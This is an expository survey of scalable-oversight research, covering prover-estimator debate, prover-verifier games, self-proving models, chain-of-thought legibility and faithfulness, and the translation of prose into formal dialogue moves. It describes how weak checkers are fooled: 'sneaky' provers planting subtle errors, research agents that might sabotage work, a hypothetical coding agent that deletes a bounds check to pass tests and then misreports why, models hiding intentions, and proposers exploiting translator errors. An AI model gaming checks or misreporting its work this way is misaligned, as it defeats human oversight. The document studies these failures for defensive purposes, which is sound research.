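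This defence fails if the proposer secretly knows which statement is false, because it could choose that statement, say "too high", and gain almost 1. The estimator must therefore know roughly what the proposer knows. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the argument would not hold if the proposer were stronger. A weak checker can't replace the estimator, although it can judge the final statement.

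### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If 60 of 90 studies support it, 15 of them would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, but the claim is overturned every time, so ρ is 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, compare this with a vote of 50 to 49, which a single wrong paper can overturn.

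| What makes the claim true | ρ |
|---|---|
| Three lines of evidence, all correct, of which any two would suffice | 1.5 |
| A majority of studies, with 60 of 90 in favour | 4 |
| A majority of papers, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 |
| All of 99 steps | 99 |

These differences multiply with every split. Three subclaims at each of ten splits produce 59,049 final statements. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 3 and ρ¹⁰ is also 59,049, so the protocol saves nothing. If any two of the three suffice, ρ¹⁰ is about 58. The difference between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty is roughly 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of splits, so training in the second case needs on the order of 58 debates to get a useful signal, rather than 59,049.

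### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem applies when the proposer has a stable breakdown of the claim and knows the correct answer to every subclaim. The proposer can then earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

Soundness doesn't require stability. For any strategy the proposer might use, there is an estimator that limits its average reward over the whole set of questions to

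(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin of error that the designer chooses. The size of the estimator grows in proportion to q × 2³^q × d²/η² (the exponent is three times q) and to the length of the question. It can also consult the proposer's strategy at every step of its computation. Together, the theorems imply that if the proposer optimises its reward against an estimator that always adapts to it, it will answer nearly all questions correctly, provided nearly all of them have suitable arguments.

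The exponential factor tightly limits the number of subclaims. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a proposer could not present 90 studies in a single split. The argument's stability would have to come from a few overlapping lines of evidence at each level.

The soundness proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds the estimator through repeated corrections, each of which requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the proposer may still succeed with a lie on a particular question.

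The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The results above come from the corrected version.

### Why some true claims fail

Suppose all 1,024 statements in an argument are true and the conclusion needs every one. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false and give each a probability of 1,023/1,024. The honest proposer knows that these probabilities are too low, but each is off by only 1/1,024. The checker would see almost exactly the same thing if the argument were obfuscated. A protocol that accepted the true argument would also have to accept the false one, so this protocol rejects both unless the designer allows a ρ large enough to cancel the savings.

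It is unclear how many true claims this excludes. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever the statements that people judge directly have enough independent evidence behind them. They say they haven't settled whether most questions have such arguments in practice. The condition seems reasonable in empirical science, where there are often several studies of the same effect. We also have good reason to distrust a conclusion that depends on a thousand uncertain human judgements all being right.

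Barnes is more doubtful, and points out in the same discussion that the condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples of obfuscation, but accepts that the honest physics debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had used independent lines of evidence.

Security claims about software look like a hard case. If 40 callers use a patched function, the patch may be safe only if all 40 check for negative positions, which makes ρ equal to 40 in a single split. The proposer could offer a public test suite, an automatic analysis and a review of the callers, and argue that any two are enough. But if the same model produced all three, they may share a mistake, and two would not be enough. For claims that depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring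 proofs that a program can check and keeping debate for less exact claims.

### What a safety case would also need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. They propose training the agent through debate so that it becomes honest, and list four claims that a developer would have to defend:

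- Training has brought the models close to their best strategies in the debate game.
- Models that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim. The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoided strategies that would earn it a high reward, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. To support the last claim, they limit the agent to an offline data centre that runs for perhaps 12 hours, returns a report and is then reset. They don't think their sketch currently makes a strong case.

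The second claim also requires good human judgements. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain kinds of statement, since the proposer writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. If people's judgements are biased, even a complete review of every branch could give the wrong answer, and debate only reaches the result of that review faster.

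### Catching lies by random choice

Li and colleagues replace the estimator's probabilities with simpler true-or-false labels, which the proposer assigns to each subclaim. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is more sensitive than the agreed ρ. Otherwise it chooses a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the outcome, so it doesn't need to identify which subclaim is false.

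If the proposer lies about a claim supported by 60 of 90 studies, at least 15 of the 60 must be false, so a random choice among them finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. In general, a lie leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each split, and therefore to a false final statement with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d splits. For ten splits in which any two of three subclaims suffice, 172 debates would expose a lie with 95% probability. This would take 172 human judgements, compared with 59,049 for a full review.

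Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But the guarantee assumes the person's final judgement is always right. If the person misjudged 1% of final statements and the checker rejected a claim after one loss, an honest proposer would win all 172 debates only about 18% of the time. Tolerating a few losses would help, but the designer would need more debates to catch a lie.

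Li and colleagues also prove a limit on any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. If the final statements are all different questions, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ judgements. Delicate true arguments are therefore a problem for all such protocols, and overcoming this limit would require some additional assumption about how people judge.

### One proposer and few human judgements

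Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on one of two equally capable models being truthful. They use a single proposer and describe the task as a computation that sometimes needs a person's judgement. No efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation, since the result may depend on every judgement being right. They therefore assume the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change.

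The proposer must commit to all the answers and prove that they lead to the claimed result. The checker then asks a person about a random sample. If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 300 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority.

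In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the checker also uses its control over the machine that runs the proposer. It saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the proposer can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. In a test where a simple image classifier stood in for the person, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for a computation that used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can save information in storage that the checker doesn't reset.

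These results make the second model look less essential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be reduced to a one-proposer protocol with the same guarantees. This fits the protocol of Li and colleagues, where the opponent only solves an optimisation problem and makes a random choice. A program on the checker's side could do both.

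Debate is still more flexible, because the proposer can decide how to break down a claim as the discussion proceeds, while Chen and colleagues need the whole computation fixed in advance. Nobody has an agreed computation for "the patch is safe" that only needs a few human verdicts filled in. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that both kinds of theory treat the human judgements as defining what is correct. If everyone the checker asks shares the same false belief about the caller, the protocol can work as designed and still approve an unsafe patch.

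### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Most of the work used a model with one billion parameters, and further runs used models with three and eight billion.

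The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the proposer's average reward remained negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had the passage. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't ensure that models learn the intended behaviour.

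They also argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale, but the experiment can't establish this. Models that can't break a claim into relevant parts don't reach the situation the theory describes, and current models are far more capable. The debates were also shallow, and none of them tested obfuscation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* had better results on mathematics problems, where debate reduced models' tendency to learn to please a judge at the expense of accuracy. A real test of prover-estimator debate would need capable models, deep arguments and flaws that neither side can find.

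## Training a proposer to write reasoning that can be checked

Guan and Hou's models did not learn to play prover-estimator debate well, but researchers have had more success with a simpler game. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues let a proposer send one message about a claim, and the checker then answers yes or no. Both players are neural networks that learn by playing, without being told what a good proof looks like. Ideally, the checker learns what evidence to demand and the proposer learns to supply it.

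### Payoffs and the order of play

The checker reads the claim and the message, and gives a probability p that the claim is true. Training then lowers each player's loss:

- The checker's loss is −log p if the claim is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false.
- The proposer's loss is −log p in both cases.

Both players want a high p for a true claim, so they cooperate. For a false claim their interests are opposed.

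Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first to a strategy (a rule for responding to every possible claim) and when the players see the claim. Suppose the proposer commits first and half of all claims are true. If its messages reveal nothing, the checker's best answer is always p = 0.5, and the proposer's average loss is about 0.69. If the messages instead let the checker sort the claims into two equal groups, one 90% true and the other 10% true, the checker answers 0.9 and 0.1, and the proposer's average loss rises to about 1.20. The proposer therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

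If the checker commits to a rule first, it can choose one that only a genuine proof satisfies, so the proposer can gain only by sending genuine proofs of true claims. A reviewer does something similar by announcing, before anyone submits a patch, that every patch needs a public test for negative positions. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that the claim appears only after the checker has committed and that the players can carry out at least one such protocol.

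The other versions have worse equilibria. When both players commit to their strategies at the same time, the checker may ignore all messages, which leaves the proposer no reason to send good ones. When the checker sees the claim before it chooses a strategy, it can pick the constant answer that is right for that claim, and it learns nothing about proofs.

In one experiment, the checker had to report the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could look at only part of the image. The proposer learned to send the location of the plus if it had the right colour. Otherwise it sent the location of the most similar-looking patch, which the checker learned to reject. Anil and colleagues then froze the checker and kept optimising the proposer's messages against it. At least 99% of the claims the checker accepted were still true. A checker trained with a proposer that always cooperated rejected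 no false claims in the same test.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues ran the first large test with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The proposer and the checker both came from the GPT-4 family, but the main checker was trained with about a thousandth of the proposer's computation. The task was to solve grade-school math problems with known answers.

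One model played two versions of the proposer, depending on its instructions. The helpful version had to write correct solutions that convinced the checker. The sneaky version had to slip in a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out. Each round of training had two phases:

1. The checker learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using samples from the original proposer and from the proposers of earlier rounds.
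2. The proposer practised against this checker. A solution with a below-average score earned −1. A solution with an above-average score earned that score if it suited the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), and lost the same amount if it did not.

Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the growing collection of solutions carried over.

One sneaky solution from a later round concerns two people who paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost of the paint. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the areas correctly, miscalculates 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gets a cost of $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The division is the solution's only mistake, whereas sneaky solutions from early rounds often had several obvious ones.

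The checker became harder to fool as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky proposers from scratch against the finished checkers, and the proposers needed more steps to find a weakness in checkers from later rounds. A checker with a hundredth of the proposer's computation resisted every attack after the first round, for as long as the attacks ran. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and they acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a checker against all possible sneaky proposers.

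The result also depended on the relative size of the models. Training became unstable with a checker ten times smaller than the main one. A checker as large as the proposer did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky proposer can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The checker could also learn to recognise writing style instead of errors. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so any difference in style between them would help the checker predict correctness. This seems to have happened with another reward scheme, which always ranked suiting the role above being convincing. A tiny classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training under that scheme, but could barely do so by the last round under the main one.

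### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

When a proposer was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the original model's. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful proposer's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

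This is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people. There is weaker evidence that people become easier to deceive with sneaky solutions as training continues. It comes from a pilot study of only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. The main study also uses a time limit in place of a gap in ability, since most adults could solve these problems in a few minutes. But a reviewer of a research result might not find the error even with unlimited time.

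### Why legibility cost accuracy

The helpful proposer was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the one trained only for correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

They suspect that it arises because the same text serves two purposes. A language model works out a problem by writing, and it may need false starts, repetition or a private shorthand to get the answer, which a reader doesn't want. Training that penalises whatever the checker finds unconvincing may also remove steps that the model needs. Sharing one set of weights between the helpful and sneaky versions may have contributed too, since the helpful version's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

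The true loss of accuracy may be smaller than 20 percentage points. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when. To reduce the loss, they suggest having one model solve the problem and a second turn the working into a proof.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

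Kim and Lee tried this remedy. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working and rewrote it for the checker. A sneaky translator also received the true answer and had to argue for a different one.

The translator was told to keep the solver's reasoning and answer, and it received a penalty of 2 whenever its final answer differed from the solver's. On 1,024 test problems, the two answers matched 99.8% of the time.

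| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's rerun of the original game | 22.3% |

The translation therefore reduced accuracy very little. The comparison with the rerun is less informative, because Kim and Lee used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues and changed several details of the training. Their rerun also did not let the proposer reason before writing its proof, which they say could be another main cause of the lost accuracy.

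Because the answer is held fixed, the translator must argue for a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems. The checker then has to catch the wrong answer. Kim and Lee penalise translations of wrong answers that score above average, in proportion to the score. But below-average translations lose 2 points, and with four translations per batch, the penalty for a high score is always less than 2. So a translation of a wrong answer still does better if it is more convincing than average.

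It is also uncertain whether the translations are easier to check, because no people judged them. In a sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver had to find the total. It computed 3 × 42 = 126 and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote down the 42, computed the 126 and then gave the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Neither text contains a false calculation, so a reader can tell which answer is right only by supplying the missing addition. Kim and Lee count the shorter translation as an improvement, but in this example the shortening removed a step needed to check the answer.

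The reward compared only final answers, so the instruction to keep the solver's reasoning did not prevent this. A stricter reward could also require every number in the translation to follow from an earlier line, which a simple program could check for school mathematics.

### Letting the checker ask questions

In all these experiments, the proposer sends a finished text and the checker never replies. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this limits what the game can achieve. Anil and colleagues' theorem assumes that the checker has a strategy that never accepts a false claim. Such a strategy exists only for problems whose true answers have short written proofs. Interactive proofs can settle many more problems because they tolerate a small chance of error.

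If the checker can sometimes be wrong, an equilibrium and a valid protocol are no longer equivalent. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a valid protocol that isn't an equilibrium, because the proposer can gain by switching to messages that get one kind of false claim accepted more often. They argue that an equilibrium can also be invalid. The original game rewards the checker for low average loss, so the checker may make more errors on rare claims to do better on common ones. For example, a checker that sees 10,000 ordinary patches for every one with a hidden data leak loses very little on average by accepting every leak.

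They propose a protocol called nip, which changes both features. The checker can ask questions over several rounds, and its loss depends on the claim it handles worst. They prove that the approximate equilibria in which the checker commits first are then exactly the valid protocols. They also give two extensions:

- In mnip, the checker questions two proposers that can't communicate with each other during the exchange, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. In theory this covers an even larger class of problems.
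- In zk-nip, the players also learn to make the exchange zero-knowledge. A second checker tries to extract extra information from the proposer, and a simulator tries to produce the same conversation without the proposer's help.

A small experiment illustrates the value of letting the checker ask questions. The models had to decide whether two networks of points and links were the same apart from their labels. With nip, the checker could pick a random point in one network and ask the proposer for its match in the other, and it learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. The checker did not improve in the original game, which allows no questions.

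The second experiment is closer to the patch example. GPT-4o had to convince GPT-4o-mini that a Python program met its written specification. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters that made at least one test fail. After eight rounds of training, nip and mnip raised the checker's accuracy by around 11% over that of a checker trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each case ten times and counted the programs that the checker misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this number, mnip the most.

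Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The solitary checker rejected too many programs, and its accuracy rose considerably when Hammond and Adam-Day mixed true labels into its training to correct this. The training also did not directly optimise for the worst case, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained. They warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and they also warn that it partly consists of training a strong model to mislead a weaker one.

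### Training against a fixed checker

A checker that learns can always have weaknesses that nobody has found. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid this by training only the proposer. People write the checker as an ordinary program and prove that it is sound. Amit and colleagues call a proposer that usually succeeds with such a checker a Self-Proving model. (A later version of the paper has the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).)

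The test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the integers −1 and 3 as proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model had output 3 instead, no proof would exist, because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

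Amit and colleagues trained a small model in several ways on numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practising against the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first method, Transcript Learning, needs a supply of proofs that the checker accepts. The second, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, has the model generate its own proofs and learn from those that pass. The model must already produce a valid proof some of the time, because otherwise it gets no signal to learn from. Training this way was also slow, taking about four million steps, compared with 100,000 for the method with intermediate steps.

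These results distinguish answering correctly from proving the answer correct. After plain imitation, the model gave the right answer almost every time but could prove it in only about three cases out of five. A checker that rejects by default would have rejected the rest, even though nearly all of those answers were correct. Adding intermediate steps removed most of this loss and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

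The guarantee covers each individual answer, unlike a high average score. If the checker accepts 6, the user doesn't need to know how often the model is right. But each kind of question needs its own checker, and in these experiments it also needed its own model. Someone must also state exactly what makes an answer correct. That is easy for divisors and possible for some properties of software, such as never reading outside a list. For a claim like "the patch is safe", a trained checker may be the only option, and confidence in its soundness then depends on which attacks people have tried.

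### Legible reasoning and faithful reasoning

Legible reasoning helps a reader verify an answer, and faithful reasoning shows how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues point out that reasoning can be either one without the other. Kim and Lee use "faithful" in a narrower sense, requiring only that the translation end with the solver's answer. A translator could ignore the solver's working, invent a different proof of the same answer and still count as faithful.

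This makes no difference if the checker can verify everything that the claim depends on. The numbers −1 and 3 prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, whether the model calculated them, remembered them or guessed. The models trained with intermediate steps often gave valid proofs for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than any of their training examples showed. Some of the computation must have happened outside the text, so the text was an incomplete record of how the models found those proofs.

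Faithfulness matters when the checker relies on something in the text that it hasn't verified, such as the proposer's report of its private tests, or when the question is about the proposer itself. Suppose a coding agent deletes a bounds check because it made one of the agent's tests fail, then writes that the check was redundant and slowed the function down. The reviewer can measure the speed and look for out-of-bounds inputs that the caller lets through. But even if both statements are true, the reviewer doesn't learn that this agent deletes safety checks to make tests pass, which would be a reason to inspect its next patch more closely. Someone investigating possible sabotage has the same difficulty, since a valid justification for an action doesn't reveal the motive.

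Measuring faithfulness is harder than measuring legibility because it requires comparing the text with a process that nobody can fully observe. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures two properties that a grader can judge from the text, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. A text in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still have full coverage, as can an admission that the model guessed on a multiple-choice question.

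The library translation would probably score well on legibility but lower on coverage, because it leaves out the addition. Coverage can catch a gap that a comparison of final answers misses. But neither score measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer. High scores on both mean that a reader can see reasoning sufficient to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it differently. The coding agent's tidy story about a redundant check could score well on both.

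Training for legibility can also make written reasoning less faithful. Rewarding a model when its working convinces a checker gives it an incentive to leave out anything that looks bad, including doubts and questionable motives. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could lead a model to hide its intentions, and they suggest training a separate translator partly for this reason. The checker's approval then affects only the translation. An investigator can still examine the solver's original working, although it may be hard to read and is not guaranteed to be complete. A system meant both to check claims and to look for signs of how the model behaves should probably keep both texts, using the translation for the first task and the working for the second.

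## Turning prose into formal moves, and where the meaning shifts

The rules of a dialogue game, and the theorems about them, apply to formal moves such as "claim p" and "why p", but reviewers and language models write ordinary sentences. Something, usually another language model, must translate each sentence, however legible, into such moves before a program can update the commitment stores or work out which arguments survive.

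If the translation is wrong, the program applies the rules correctly to an argument that nobody made. The mistake tends to spread, because later moves refer to the record, not the original words. Drift is the growing difference between what the words of an exchange mean and what the formal record says the parties asserted, attacked or conceded. A drifted record may contain the wrong type of move, a statement with the wrong meaning, or an attack on the wrong target.

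### One sentence, six steps

Suppose the checker objects that the patch is unsafe because it removes a bounds check, and the proposer writes: "True, this removes a check, but the caller should already check the position."

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) lists four standard tasks in extracting arguments from text: dividing it into segments, classifying the segments, finding which ones are related, and deciding whether each relation is support or attack. A dialogue system also has to restate each segment as a proposition, compare it with what the speaker has already said, and fill in premises that the speaker left out.

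| Step | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Split the text | "this removes a check" and "the caller should already check the position" |
| Classify the moves | a concession, then a counterargument |
| Restate the propositions | the patch removes a bounds check; the caller probably checks the position |
| Match them to earlier statements | the checker has already stated the removal; the remark about the caller is new |
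| Supply unstated premises | the caller's check covers the same positions, and no other code calls the function |
| Identify the target | the step from "removes a bounds check" to "not safe" |

### How each step can go wrong

The sentence contains both a concession and a counterargument, so a system that gives it only one label loses one of them. This would happen in PERSUASIO, a debate platform that Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built on Prakken's rules in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. Its translating model is instructed to give each sentence exactly one label. If the model chose "concede", it would also have to identify what the proposer had conceded, and it might pick the checker's main claim, that the patch is not safe. Conceding the opponent's opening claim ends a PERSUASIO debate, so the proposer would lose in the middle of its reply.

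Dividing the text more finely risks separating a claim from its conditions. If the proposer had written that the caller checks the position "when the request comes from the web form", the system might store the main clause without that condition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves the conditions under which it is true.

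Classification errors can favour either side. Under PERSUASIO's instructions, a reason is a "since" move only if it answers a challenge. The checker objected but didn't ask "why", so the remark about the caller would be recorded as a separate claim. Unless a later step linked it to the objection, the objection would have no answer on the record and the patch would fail. Another instruction is to label sentences containing "why" as challenges, which a dishonest proposer could exploit by asking, "Why would a caller ever pass a negative position?" Readers would take this to mean that no caller does, but the record would contain only a request for the checker's reasons. The proposer would then have nothing to withdraw if somebody found a caller that passes −1.

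When the system restates the remark about the caller, it can easily drop the word "should". The proposer may have meant that the caller probably checks the position, or that it is the caller's job to check it. Neither means that the caller does. If the record reads "the caller checks the position" and the checker knows of no objection, the counterargument succeeds and the patch passes. If the record kept "should", a reviewer would see that somebody still has to read the caller's code. Dropping the word can also make an honest proposer appear to have asserted something false, when it had only stated an expectation, once the checker points out that negative positions get through.

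The word "check" also changes its sense within the sentence. The check that the patch removes rejects positions below 0 and above 9, while the caller's check rejects only those above 9. Suppose the record uses one symbol for both and contains this argument:

1. If the caller does the check, the patch is safe.
2. The caller does the check.
3. Therefore, the patch is safe.

Statement 1 is true if "the check" covers both ends of the list, and statement 2 is true if it covers only the upper end. No single meaning makes both true. A proof program would still accept the argument, because both statements use the same symbol and the inference is valid. The translation has hidden a fallacy that a reader of the original sentence might have noticed.

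Matching new statements to old ones can hide a concession. PERSUASIO uses a model to judge whether a new statement is already among the speaker's commitments or "semantically similar" to one of them, and discards it if so. Suppose the checker points out the gap for negative values and the proposer answers, "The caller checks that the position isn't too large." This answer concedes the gap, but it resembles "the caller checks the position", so PERSUASIO may discard it as a repetition. The record then shows the proposer still standing by its original claim, in deadlock with the checker, when it should show that the proposer admitted the gap. When the proposer later mentions its private tests, they break the deadlock in its favour.

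The meaning can also shift when the system handles premises that nobody stated. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise or conclusion an enthymeme. If the system fails to add "no other code calls the function", the checker has no statement to question, and the patch may pass even though a second caller does no check. If the system adds too much, such as "every caller in the program does the same check", the checker can refute a premise that the proposer never relied on, and an honest proposer would lose because of the system's error.

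Xydis (2021), in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, notes that enthymemes can cause misunderstandings in a dialogue. Asking the speaker what was left unstated is safer than guessing. In an earlier volume, Xydis (2020) proposes moves that let a player have an enthymeme expanded backward or forward, or clear up a misunderstanding about it. Xydis conjectures that if the participants play "logically perfectly", the status of each enthymeme in the dialogue will match its status in the corresponding Dung framework. A checker that is weaker than its proposer may not play that well, but it can still use the moves.

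Finally, the system has to record the remark about the caller as an attack on the inference from the missing check to the danger. If it instead records the remark as a denial that the patch removes a check, the attack fails because anyone can see the deleted line, and the proposer appears to contradict its own concession. Similarly, if the system records the checker's reply, "the caller's check misses negative values", as a comment instead of an attack, the proposer's counterargument stands unopposed and the patch may get through.

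With gradual semantics, misreading one link can greatly change a claim's strength. In Alfano and colleagues' example, the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts with a strength of 0.7. An argument about higher costs (0.6) attacks it, and an argument about investing the revenue in renewable energy (0.8) supports it, giving a final strength of 0.71. If the system misread the support as an attack, the same formula would give 0.24. If it misread the attack as support, the formula would give 0.90.

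Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the system records one sentence correctly 89% of the time, and all five remarks in the patch example 55% of the time. Many of the errors would not affect the verdict. But they may not be random, because the proposer writes the sentences. With enough practice against the same translator, a proposer could learn which wordings the translator gets wrong in the proposer's favour. None of the soundness theorems for dialogue games covers this, because they all start from formal moves.

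### Prakken's rules in free-text debates

PERSUASIO is the largest test so far of Prakken's rules on ordinary prose. Two speakers, one from the left and one from the right, debated the trade-offs of government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Each turn could have up to five sentences. A model labelled every sentence as one of the six moves, and further model calls updated the commitment stores. A speaker lost by conceding the other's opening claim or retracting their own. If nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw.

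There were 22 debaters. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates, who took part in about six debates each without knowing whether their opponents were human. The other nine were versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations:

- The basic version wrote its reply in one go.
- The multi-agent version worked out which replies the rules allowed, generated three candidate sentences for each, and chose the most persuasive ones.
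- The third version also retrieved examples of political arguments from a database.

The 192 debates comprised 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people.

Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters in two ways. The formal ranking used the results of the debates. For the perceived ranking, crowdworkers read two excerpts of four turns each and decided which of two speakers was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which makes 9,702 judgements. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that the probability of i beating j is

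e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The nine model configurations took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and people took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its printed ranking has five.) Some debaters placed very differently in the two rankings.

| Debater | Perceived rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
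| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The rankings put about 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with an expected 50% for two unrelated rankings. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at rhetorical polish than at rigorous argument, while people show the opposite pattern. That seems too strong even on their own figures. Although the best students were competitive with the models in the formal ranking, the models' average place was 8, the students' was about 14, and the bottom eight places all went to students.

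The formal ranking is also a doubtful measure of rigour. A model lost when it, rather than an independent judge, decided that it had conceded or retracted its opening claim, so a debater that never gave in could not lose, however bad its arguments were. In Caminada's games, by contrast, the rules force a concession as soon as it is due. The prompts also told the models that conceding and retracting were the least persuasive moves. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others, which would distort the ranking. A debater's rank may therefore depend as much on how readily it and its opponents concede as on logic.

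Translation errors could have decided some of the debates too. GPT-4o labelled the moves and updated the commitments whenever a person took part. Robinson and colleagues had tested it on 60 labelled sentences, where its macro-F1 was only a little over 0.6. (This score accounts for both missed and false labels, averaged over the six types of move, and a perfect classifier would score 1.) Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question", which matters because only "why" obliges the other side to give a reason. Leaving out either type raised the score to between 0.72 and 0.78. Models also decided whether two statements meant the same thing and whether a sentence conceded the opening claim. The paper gives no error rate for those decisions, and a single false concession would have ended a debate.

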